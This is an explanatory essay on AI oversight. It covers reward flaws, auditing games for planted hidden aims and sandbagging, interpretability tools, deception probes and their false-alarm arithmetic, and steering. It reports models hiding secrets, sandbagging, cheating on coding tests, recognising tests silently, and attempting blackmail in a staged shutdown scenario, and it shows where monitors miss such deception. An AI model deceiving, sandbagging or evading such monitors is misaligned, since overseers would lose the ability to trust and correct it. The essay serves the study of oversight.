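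Marks worries about a problem that requires less cunning from the AI. The people who score an AI's answers can reward only what looks good to them. If the AI stumbles on subtle mistakes that make its work look better than it is, training will reward those mistakes. The AI might also come to care about whether someone presses the "thumbs up" button rather than whether that person is happy. If the two always go together in training, both motives earn the same score. Gradient descent has then improved the score that the overseers chose, without anyone tricking it, and a more powerful training method will be better at finding the flaws in that score.

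Overseers who discover an AI's lie can train against it. But in the podcast interview *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Ajeya Cotra worries that the AI might then learn to lie only when nobody would find out, as the salesman might after his fine. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly fear that careless engineers would respond to an alarm for deceptive thoughts by retraining the AI until the alarm stopped going off.

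### Evolution and birth control

Pessimists often support these worries with an example from biology. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people enjoy sex and sweet food for their own sake, and they invented contraception. Soares compares optimists to someone who has trained squirrels to reproduce and is pleased that they haven't invented birth control. Squirrels aren't clever enough to invent it, so their behaviour is little evidence of what cleverer squirrels would do. Samin adds that evolution, too, had "white-box" access to the design of humans.

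That last claim is doubtful, because evolution had access to people's genes but not to everything in their brains. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that the genome contains nothing that a person learns during life. The brain has more than 30,000 connections for each of the genome's roughly 3 billion letters. Evolution is therefore like someone who can adjust a training procedure but not the network it trains, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself. Pope also compares evolution to a random search that tries slightly different copies and keeps the best, and he considers each step of such a search much weaker than a step of gradient descent.

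Barnett and colleagues think human learning is a better comparison. Someone who grows up in a culture where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. The example is fair, but it involves a human child, and Byrnes would say that children are born with drives to fit in and to imitate others.

The reply weakens evolution as a precedent, but gradient descent can also produce the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of a video game level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level. Unlike evolution, the researchers could notice this, put the coin in different places and train the AI again.

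Pope has written much more about the differences between evolution and training. One essay addresses the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable but its good behaviour doesn't extend to its new abilities. The essay won him a $50,000 first prize from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

### AIs that keep learning

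Tests and saved copies are most useful when the AI that people use is the same as the one that passed the tests. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so developers can release exactly the model they tested. People can change after a test, so a pilot who passed a medical examination in January may be unfit to fly in June.

Byrnes expects the most powerful future AIs to keep learning as they think, as people do. A person who spends ten minutes on a hard scientific question changes her brain while she is thinking, and what she learns in the first five minutes helps her in the next five. If an AI worked like this, even reading the morning newspaper would change its weights and cast doubt on all its earlier tests. He also notes that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain's own learning removing it. Byrnes therefore wants Pope and Belrose to say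 openly that their essay applies only to AIs trained much like today's language models.

Belrose denies this. She thinks her argument holds for any AI that people train by adjusting its weights directly, and that researchers could test the effects of continued learning by letting copies of an AI learn in different environments and seeing how each turned out. Learning on the job is known to be unstable, she adds, but the instability damages an AI's abilities as well as its good behaviour. Someone would have to explain why it should damage the behaviour much more than the abilities, and in ways that testing would miss.

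Her reply is reasonable, and no school can find out how a pupil will turn out by giving several copies of him different teachers. But copies can test only a few of the sequences of experiences that an AI might have. Even ten documents can be read in more than 3.6 million different orders, though most of these would presumably make little difference. Overseers can also return an AI to the last version that passed its tests, which erases whatever it has learned since, or stop it learning altogether. Employers can't do either of these things to people, but a company that needs its AI to learn from every customer may be unwilling to do them.

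### The case nobody can rehearse

The remaining objection is that overseers can test an AI in almost every situation except the one that matters most, in which it really could overpower them. Samin argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would recognise a simulation, so its overseers could not trick it into believing it had the chance to take over. If it behaved well, they wouldn't know whether it would do the same outside the simulation.

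Soares accepts that overseers will develop theories about how an AI will behave in that situation, partly by experimenting on its weights. But first theories often fail under new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed every test for a very long time but turned out to be wrong at very high energies. Physicists were able to revise the theory, whereas people who were wrong about a superhuman AI might not survive to correct their mistake.

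Barnett and colleagues reply that this assumes a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist people and AIs strong enough to destroy them. They offer Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world either. If AIs pass through a similar stage, some will resist control in ways that people can survive, and developers can learn from those failures as engineers learned from car and plane accidents.

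This makes the speed of progress very important, and the two sides agree about it more than they seem to. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from scenarios in which capabilities jump suddenly, because people would then have much less time to notice and correct a problem. She expects gradual progress, with well-tested AIs from one generation helping to align the next. Marks is also very optimistic about AIs that are not much smarter than the smartest people. He worries mainly about much smarter AIs that behave well in a laboratory and then do things in the outside world that are hard for people to monitor.

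## How much of an AI's thinking can be read?

Overseers can't remove a bad intention from an AI by hand until they have found it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposed a way to look for one in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after prescribing a drug. He also hopes such scans would help settle the argument about scheming. He writes that nobody has caught a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought outside artificial tests, so people have had to argue from theory.

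Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, was more cautious and would bet strongly only on reaching that goal within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was that reliable.

Two of Anthropic's own papers suggest that it had not reached the goal by the middle of 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns activations into English but often gets the details wrong. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) can list some of the concepts a model is using, but they are not comfortable claiming that watching these would be enough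 to catch a misaligned plan. It may also be hard to tell when anyone has reached the goal, because a count of the problems found doesn't show how many remain. Economists have the same difficulty with undetected fraud.

### Splitting activations into features

The obvious way to read a network is to look at one unit at a time. This worked fairly well on image-recognition networks, where researchers found units that responded to cars or to wheels. But in language models, most units respond to several unrelated things. The reason seems to be superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by using overlapping patterns across many units, with one pattern for each concept.

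Suppose a tiny model has two units and three concepts. It represents "bridge" as (1, 0), "fog" as (0, 1) and "San Francisco" as (0.6, 0.8). If the units read (3, 4), the model could be representing three parts bridge and four parts fog, or five parts San Francisco, because

$$3\,(1,0)+4\,(0,1)=5\,(0.6,0.8)=(3,4).$$

A sparse autoencoder settles such questions in favor of the explanation with fewer concepts, which here is San Francisco. It is a second network that researchers train on a huge number of activations to rebuild each one from a few patterns in a long list. These patterns are called features. The researchers don't choose the features in advance. After training, they or another AI work out what each one means from the texts that activate it most. Favoring fewer concepts is usually sensible, because most concepts are irrelevant to any given sentence, but it gives the wrong reading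 if the text was about a bridge in fog.

Researchers can check what a feature does by changing it and watching the output. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but the feature may also do things its label doesn't cover.

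Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, those features cover at most about 3 percent of the concepts in Sonnet. Even a complete list would not explain what the model does with the concepts.

### Tracing a computation

Anthropic next traced how some features activate others, in chains that researchers call circuits. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

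To trace one, they take a single prompt and estimate how much each feature contributed to the answer. If a feature has activation $a$ and the answer has score $y$, the contribution is roughly

$$a\times\frac{\partial y}{\partial a},$$

which is the strength of the feature multiplied by how sensitive the answer is to it. A feature with activation 3 and slope 2 contributes about 6. Doing the same for the effects of features on each other produces a diagram of the path from input to output, known as an attribution graph. The estimate treats the network as if it were linear near its current state, so researchers still have to change the features to confirm it.

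Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to explain a puzzling mistake by Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an easy sum with the answer 491 and told it to use a calculator tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. According to the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 had become active while the model was still reading the question, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's answer. The model had worked out the sum in advance and kept its own result. An overseer who saw only the output might have thought the tool had worked.

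Each graph explains one answer to one prompt. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and when he wrote, researchers had found only a small number of them by hand. Tracing is therefore more useful for investigating a known incident than for checking a whole model.

### Translating activations into words

Features and circuits take a lot of interpretation, but the natural language autoencoder, built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, produces paragraphs that anyone can read. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers train both copies on summaries written by another AI, then reward the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately.

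They measure success as the share of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{variance of the activations}}.$$

A score of 0 means an autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means its reconstruction is perfect. The autoencoders scored between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training and between 0.6 and 0.8 after it. The score covers only the activations at one layer of the network, so it doesn't mean the descriptions account for 60 to 80 percent of the model's behaviour.

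The most convincing check on the method came from a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and it found such examples when it searched the training data.

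Researchers can also edit a description and feed the change back into the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the team changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and replaced the references to its carrots and habits. The second copy turned the edited text into a change in the activation, and the model then wrote about a mouse or a house instead. This steering worked about half the time, and some of the couplets were very odd.

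But the descriptions also contain many false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The descriptions' broad themes are more reliable than their details, and a claim that recurs at several points in the text is more likely to be true. An overseer can check claims about the text by reading it, but has nowhere to look up claims about what the model intends, which matter most for control.

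A good reconstruction score doesn't remove this problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description holds enough information to recreate the activation. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which researchers started one autoencoder with implausible claims. After training, its reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary one.

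The two copies might even develop a private code, in which a false statement reliably stands for something true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes how to look for one by having an independent network do the rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score. This is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against codes that use false statements, because paraphrasing and translation preserve a statement's meaning.

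Other researchers measure how much of a text they can recover from an activation. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) recovered text from the last activation of each short passage, then had an AI answer questions about the passage using only that text. On activations from an open model with 8 billion weights, an earlier method called Activation Oracle scored 0.38 out of 1 on the gist and 0.47 on details. Their method scored about 0.62 on both. This is progress, but an overseer usually already has the passage and wants to know how the model interprets it.

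Each activation also takes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) to describe, so it is impractical to read every step of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The concepts a model is ready to name

Gurnee and colleagues developed a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, which lists the single words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Let $h_\ell$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\text{final}}$ the activation at the last layer, from which the model picks its next word. The lens uses the average slope

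$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

across 1,000 varied prompts. In the simplest case, suppose that raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, with an average of 2, so an activation of 1.5 adds about 3 to the score of "spider". Averaging matters because it picks out what the model is *disposed* to say in general, rather than what it happens to be saying in one text.

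The lens often finds words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the words it found included "spider". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that each needed an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as expected in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a harder test, the same swap had to work across several questions about a country, month, animal or number. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

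The paper compares these concepts to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. The model's version is small. It holds about 25 word patterns at a time and never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

The lens can read only a small part of the model's representation of a concept, but that part has most of the influence on what the model can report. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into the part the lens can read, which had 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the readable part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest.

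It has much less influence on routine work. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
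| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model kept writing Spanish because that skill doesn't rely on the workspace. It could also still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions after the ten strongest patterns at each point were removed, but with the heaviest removal it failed almost all the questions with an unstated step.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad habit could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough, and the lens might then miss it. An elaborate new plot would be easier to detect than a small, well-practised dishonesty. The lens also detects only concepts that fit in a single word or fragment, and it finds almost nothing in the first third of the network. It doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, so a list containing "dog", "man" and "bites" doesn't reveal who bit whom. Hugging Face's *J-Space*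 sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### What a model writes down

A chain of thought should be informative because a language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it must produce some text. A longer line of reasoning has to pass through that text. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this when they removed the strongest workspace patterns from Sonnet 4.5. The model's scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, so it was doing part of its reasoning in the written steps.

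A model can do short calculations without writing them out, however. Given $(4+17)\times 2+7$, Opus 4.5 answered 49 without showing its working, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Any computation that fits within the model's layers can influence the answer without appearing in the text.

To test whether a stated reason is a real one, researchers can remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a staged scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 71 percent of runs that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed patterns for words such as "fake" and "simulation". After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The stated reason was therefore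 a real cause but a fairly minor one, since the model still refused in most runs, often writing that blackmail was wrong.

A model can also give reasons that had nothing to do with its choice. The same researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, picking the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 percent of cases. Its argument can't have been the reason for the choice, because the researchers had made it. As the model argued, the lens often showed the word "BUT" in capitals, an objection that almost never appeared in the text.

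A model can also fail to mention what influenced its answer. In a toy experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when a user asked for one. When the instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This result is fragile, and the team couldn't reliably reproduce it with Anthropic's public version of the model.

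The same team compared what Opus 4.6 wrote in 16 standard evaluations with what its activations suggested. They translated 50 activations from each transcript and counted the transcript if any translation suggested that the model had recognised a test. They counted more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. For comparison, they counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

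These figures don't measure how often the model is dishonest, because it may have recognised a test without behaving any differently, and the translations can be wrong. The result was also reversed in the blackmail scenario, where the written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the translations did, apparently because 50 activations were too few to catch the relevant passage. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat a thought's absence from the chain of thought as evidence that the model didn't have it.

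### Compared with a living brain

Amodei's comparison with an MRI understates how much detail researchers can record inside a language model. A hospital scan can find a tumour, but it doesn't show what the patient is planning. Neuroscientists have found single brain cells, often called "Jennifer Aniston" neurons, that seem to respond to a particular person. But they can't record a whole brain in that detail, whereas researchers can record a whole language model.

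AI researchers can also check their readings by changing a thought and seeing what happens. They can replace "spider" with "ant" inside the model halfway through a sentence, leave everything else alone, and see whether its answer about the number of legs changes from 8 to 6. Neuroscientists can't do this with a person. To find out which thoughts are conscious, scientists have relied heavily on asking people what they noticed, so they depend on those people's honesty and memory.

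Experiments on a model are also quick. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory for human brains, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they questioned one of Anthropic's researchers in May and early June 2026, and that the company's report changed partly in response while they were still writing their commentary.

A brain is harder to read than a language model partly because its signals can circulate for as long as a thought lasts, so a person can think about a plan for days without putting any of it into words. A present-day language model has to write something down once its reasoning needs more steps than its layers allow. This limit is part of why the model is easier to read, and developers could lose that advantage by building an AI that can think at length without writing.

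## Does looking inside an AI find and correct hidden aims better than watching what it does?

Researchers can test this by hiding an aim in a model and seeing who finds it. Sam Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic did so in "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (March 2025). In their "auditing game", a red team trains a model to have a secret aim, and blue teams try to discover it.

In this game the secret aim was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. Reward models have known biases, and the red team taught its model to exploit them. For example, the model would add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that the red team also trained the model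 not to reveal the aim.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the model's hidden aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

The result favors inside access, but only four teams took part. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The winners could also search the training data as well as look inside the model, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes their success largely to the data. Searching that data shows what the AI learned from, rather than what happens inside it. No employer can search everything an employee has learned from, so the result still supports the view that AIs are easier to investigate than people. But it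 is weak evidence about whether reading activations helps.

### Secrets that come out under questioning

Later experiments tested the methods separately. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one gave advice suited to a user of a particular sex. A second, smaller language model then tried to guess the secret with help from either inside or outside methods.

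The best outside method was prefilling. The investigator writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling methods revealed the coded instruction and the user's sex more than 90 percent of the time. They did less well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. They did better when the investigator asked for it in another language.

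Methods for looking inside the model also helped, though less. They included sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, and the logit lens, which shows which words a model would predict from an intermediate layer. The team took the same readings from the original model, which had no secret, and in most cases these didn't help the guesser at all. So the readings from the model with the secret did contain traces of it. But a model may not need to represent its secret to refuse a direct question, and then its activations contain no trace of it.

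In an earlier draft of the paper, methods that look inside the model seemed much better at finding the secret word. The training data was almost all related to the secret, so the model's activations were always biased towards it. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated text, most of that advantage disappeared.

Researchers class prefilling as a black-box method because it needs no access to activations. But a detective can't start a suspect's confession and have the suspect sincerely finish it. So if black-box methods do better in these experiments, it doesn't follow that the methods people use on each other would too.

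### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

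| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

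The three best tools all work from outside the model. Inside tools did help with one group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. One model in that group was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with each of two outside tools.

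Against models with the stronger training, tools that look inside the model lowered the investigator's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The hardest group had learned from examples of the behaviour before receiving this training. Against them, 9 of the 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. Outside methods therefore did better than inside tools mainly against models that were not very good at hiding, and neither approach worked well against the models that hid best.

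Tools that look inside the model failed partly because the investigator made poor use of what they found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have identified the cheating from the same clue. The figures therefore reflect both the quality of the tools and the skill of the investigator, which was a fairly small model.

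Results also depend on what is hidden in the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three inside methods improved on questioning alone for racial bias, but one of them, which changes the model's activations, reduced the discovery rate by 0.21 for age bias. Outside methods did best on models whose outputs tended to state their bias.

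If a model will reveal its behaviour to anyone who asks well, an inside tool may seem useful just because it prompted better questions. Many comparisons have this flaw, but *Pando* (2026) controls for it by varying whether models explain themselves faithfully, misleadingly or not at all, and by giving every method the same record of questions and answers. When the explanations were faithful, outside questioning matched or beat every inside method. An overseer would most want inside methods for models that don't explain themselves faithfully.

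All these secrets are artificial, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that works on planted behaviours will also work on those that arise naturally. This could bias the comparison either way. Narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations, making inside methods look better than they are. Outside methods may also look too good, because a model with a planted habit may have no reason to resist questioning.

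### Models that hide what they can do

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game with a different secret, sandbagging, in which an AI hides its abilities during a test, for example so that its developers release it with weaker safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a blue team five models, two of which were sandbagging. In the first phase, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. After 160 hours of work, it had classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging.

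Outside methods caused most of the blue team's errors. Many prompts raised the scores of benign models as much as those of sandbagging models, and benign models made mistakes that looked deliberate. The probes gave consistently high readings on one of the two sandbagging models, and relying on them would have made the predictions somewhat better. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits of speech that the red team had given some of the models, and the blue team didn't trust them.

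In the second phase, the team could train the models. It trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test problem, expecting a model that had been hiding its ability to improve sharply. This exposed the sandbagger that the team had missed and cleared one model that was not sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. It ran out of time to try the method on every test, and later analysis suggests that the method would have caught the other sandbagger too.

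The training always restored the hidden ability, but it couldn't always show which models had been hiding one, because some models that weren't hiding anything also improved. So inside access corrected the problem more reliably than it found it, and nobody had to understand the models' activations. This fits Pope and Belrose's claim that training gives overseers power without understanding. But the training worked because the overseers had a correct solution to train on. They have no equivalent for an unknown aim, because they don't know which behaviour to correct.

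### Lie detectors for activations

A probe avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting activations because it answers a single question, such as whether a model is being deceptive. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed an influential version in 2025. To train it, researchers show a model each statement twice, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, once with instructions to give accurate information and once with instructions to give false information. The probe learns which differences in the activations go with the instruction to give false information.

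Suppose the activations average (3, 1) when a model is being deceptive and (1, 2) when it is honest. The difference between them is $d=(2,-1)$, and a simple probe gives any activation $h$ the score

$$d\cdot h = 2h_1-h_2.$$

The deceptive average scores 5 and the honest one 0, so a threshold of 3 would separate them. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers, then averages its scores over the words of the answer. Running it takes very little compute.

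Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reproduced this probe on an open model with 70 billion weights. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe detected 86.7 percent of the deceptive answers in a role-playing test. Its accuracy index was 0.963, compared with the 0.90 that the National Research Council had generously given its hypothetical polygraph on the same scale.

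They then tried probes on lies that nobody had planted for an experiment. Chinese developers train some of their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers about these subjects but sometimes give true ones, so they seem to contain the correct information. On the larger of two models, a probe flagged 85.7 percent of the untruthful answers but also 43.0 percent of the truthful ones. On the smaller model, the figures were 68.7 percent and 3.2 percent.

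Questioning the models without looking inside them worked at least as well as the probe. The researchers showed each model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The larger model caught 80.9 percent of its own untruthful answers, with 8.3 percent false alarms. The smaller one caught 95.5 percent, but with 29.0 percent false alarms. If false alarms and missed lies count equally, questioning clearly beats the probe on the larger model and roughly ties with it on the smaller one. But this method depends on the model answering the question honestly, and a model that was lying to protect a secret aim could lie about its answer too.

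*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents, which take many steps and use tools. The probe for falsification had an accuracy index of 0.979, even higher than in the role-playing test. It caught 56.8 percent of falsifications when its threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral steps, but only 18.9 percent when set to flag 1 percent. The index can be high even if a probe performs poorly at the strict thresholds an overseer would need, because it summarises performance over every possible threshold, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be usable.

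### The polygraph's arithmetic again

Suppose an overseer has 10,000 answers from AI systems, 10 of them deceptive. The table applies the published rates to these 10,000 answers and repeats the two polygraph results for comparison.

| Test | Deceivers caught, out of 10 | Honest cases flagged, out of 9,990 | Chance that a flagged case is deceptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 200 |
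| Polygraph, strict setting | 2 | 39 | 1 in 20 |
| Probe, role-playing test | 8.7 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| Probe, agents, 1% false alarms | 1.9 | 100 | 1 in 54 |
| Probe, agents, 2% false alarms | 5.7 | 200 | 1 in 36 |
| Probe, censored answers, larger model | 8.6 | 4,296 | 1 in 500 |
| Probe, censored answers, smaller model | 6.9 | 320 | 1 in 48 |

At its best, the probe catches slightly more deceivers than the sensitive polygraph and accuses one-sixteenth as many honest people. At its worst, it is less useful than the polygraph. On agents at 1 percent, it catches no more deceivers than the strict polygraph and raises more than twice as many false alarms. Even its best result includes 12 false alarms for every deceiver it catches.

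The US Department of Energy had no better test to follow the polygraph with, but it is easy to give an AI a second test. If that test had the same error rates as the best probe and made its mistakes independently, about 7.5 of the 10 deceivers would fail both tests, along with only one honest case. Running the same probe twice wouldn't achieve this, because the second test has to make mistakes for different reasons from the first. In the British game, for example, a harmless habit of speech would have set off the probe again the next time.

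Overseers can also pool many answers from one model. An honest model would set off the best probe about 100 times in 10,000 answers, give or take 10. A model that lied once in 100 answers would set it off about 186 times, so the overseer could tell something was wrong without knowing which answers were lies. But a model that lied once in 1,000 answers would set it off only about 109 times, which could easily be chance. The comparison also depends on knowing how often an honest version of the same model would set off the probe. Taylor and colleagues report that one innocent model looked guilty partly because the blue team had measured its normal level on too few conversations.

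### Why the laboratory rates may not hold

Most tests of probes use models told to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the probe on its larger model had an accuracy index of 0.98 for instructed and spontaneous deception together. When the researchers separated the two kinds, the probe detected instructed deception almost perfectly but could barely distinguish spontaneous deception from truth. A probe may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie, or that the model is playing a liar. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines such failures and proposes training probes on simple facts chosen to remove these misleading cues.

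The false alarm rates in *AgentDecept* apply to single neutral steps, so an honest agent's chance of being flagged also depends on the length of the task. If the agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1 percent chance of setting off the probe, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one will. An overseer who investigated every agent with even one flagged step would spend most of the time on honest ones.

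A deeper problem is that nobody has good examples of the deception that matters most. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a detector has to be tested on strategic deception, in which an AI tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. They compare simpler deception to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but that doesn't mean the model is trying to make Alice believe anything.

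Role-play raises the same doubt, since a model playing a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a false statement might be sincere. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation slightly and checking whether the behaviour changes as it would if it were strategic. With the dog, one could check whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. Each example takes slow, careful work, and they don't think any available shortcut is enough on its own. Until there are better examples, even a perfect score on today's tests wouldn't show that a probe could catch an AI plotting against its overseers.

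### Changing what the overseer finds

The difference $d$ between deceptive and honest activations can also be used to change a model. If its activation is (3, 1), subtracting (2, −1) gives (1, 2), the honest average. This is called steering. In general, the overseer replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h'=h+\alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction to strengthen and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses it.

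Anthropic used steering when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which might partly explain its good behaviour. The system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, which made it behave worse in some tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites this work as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods (Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). A similar intervention in the later blackmail experiment also made the same model behave worse.

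This is a real advantage over human institutions, because an employer can't make a job applicant forget that he is being interviewed. But the intervention made the test more realistic without correcting the model, and it showed that some of the model's good behaviour had depended on believing it was being tested.

Casademunt and colleagues used steering to make models more truthful. Over ten answers to each question, the larger censored model's answers included 69 percent of the relevant facts without steering and 85 percent with it. Steering also more than halved the share of facts that the answers contradicted. It raised the smaller model only from 26 to 40 percent, while ordinary training on honest answers to unrelated questions raised that model to 73 percent. On the larger model, this training did worse than steering. No method stopped all the false answers.

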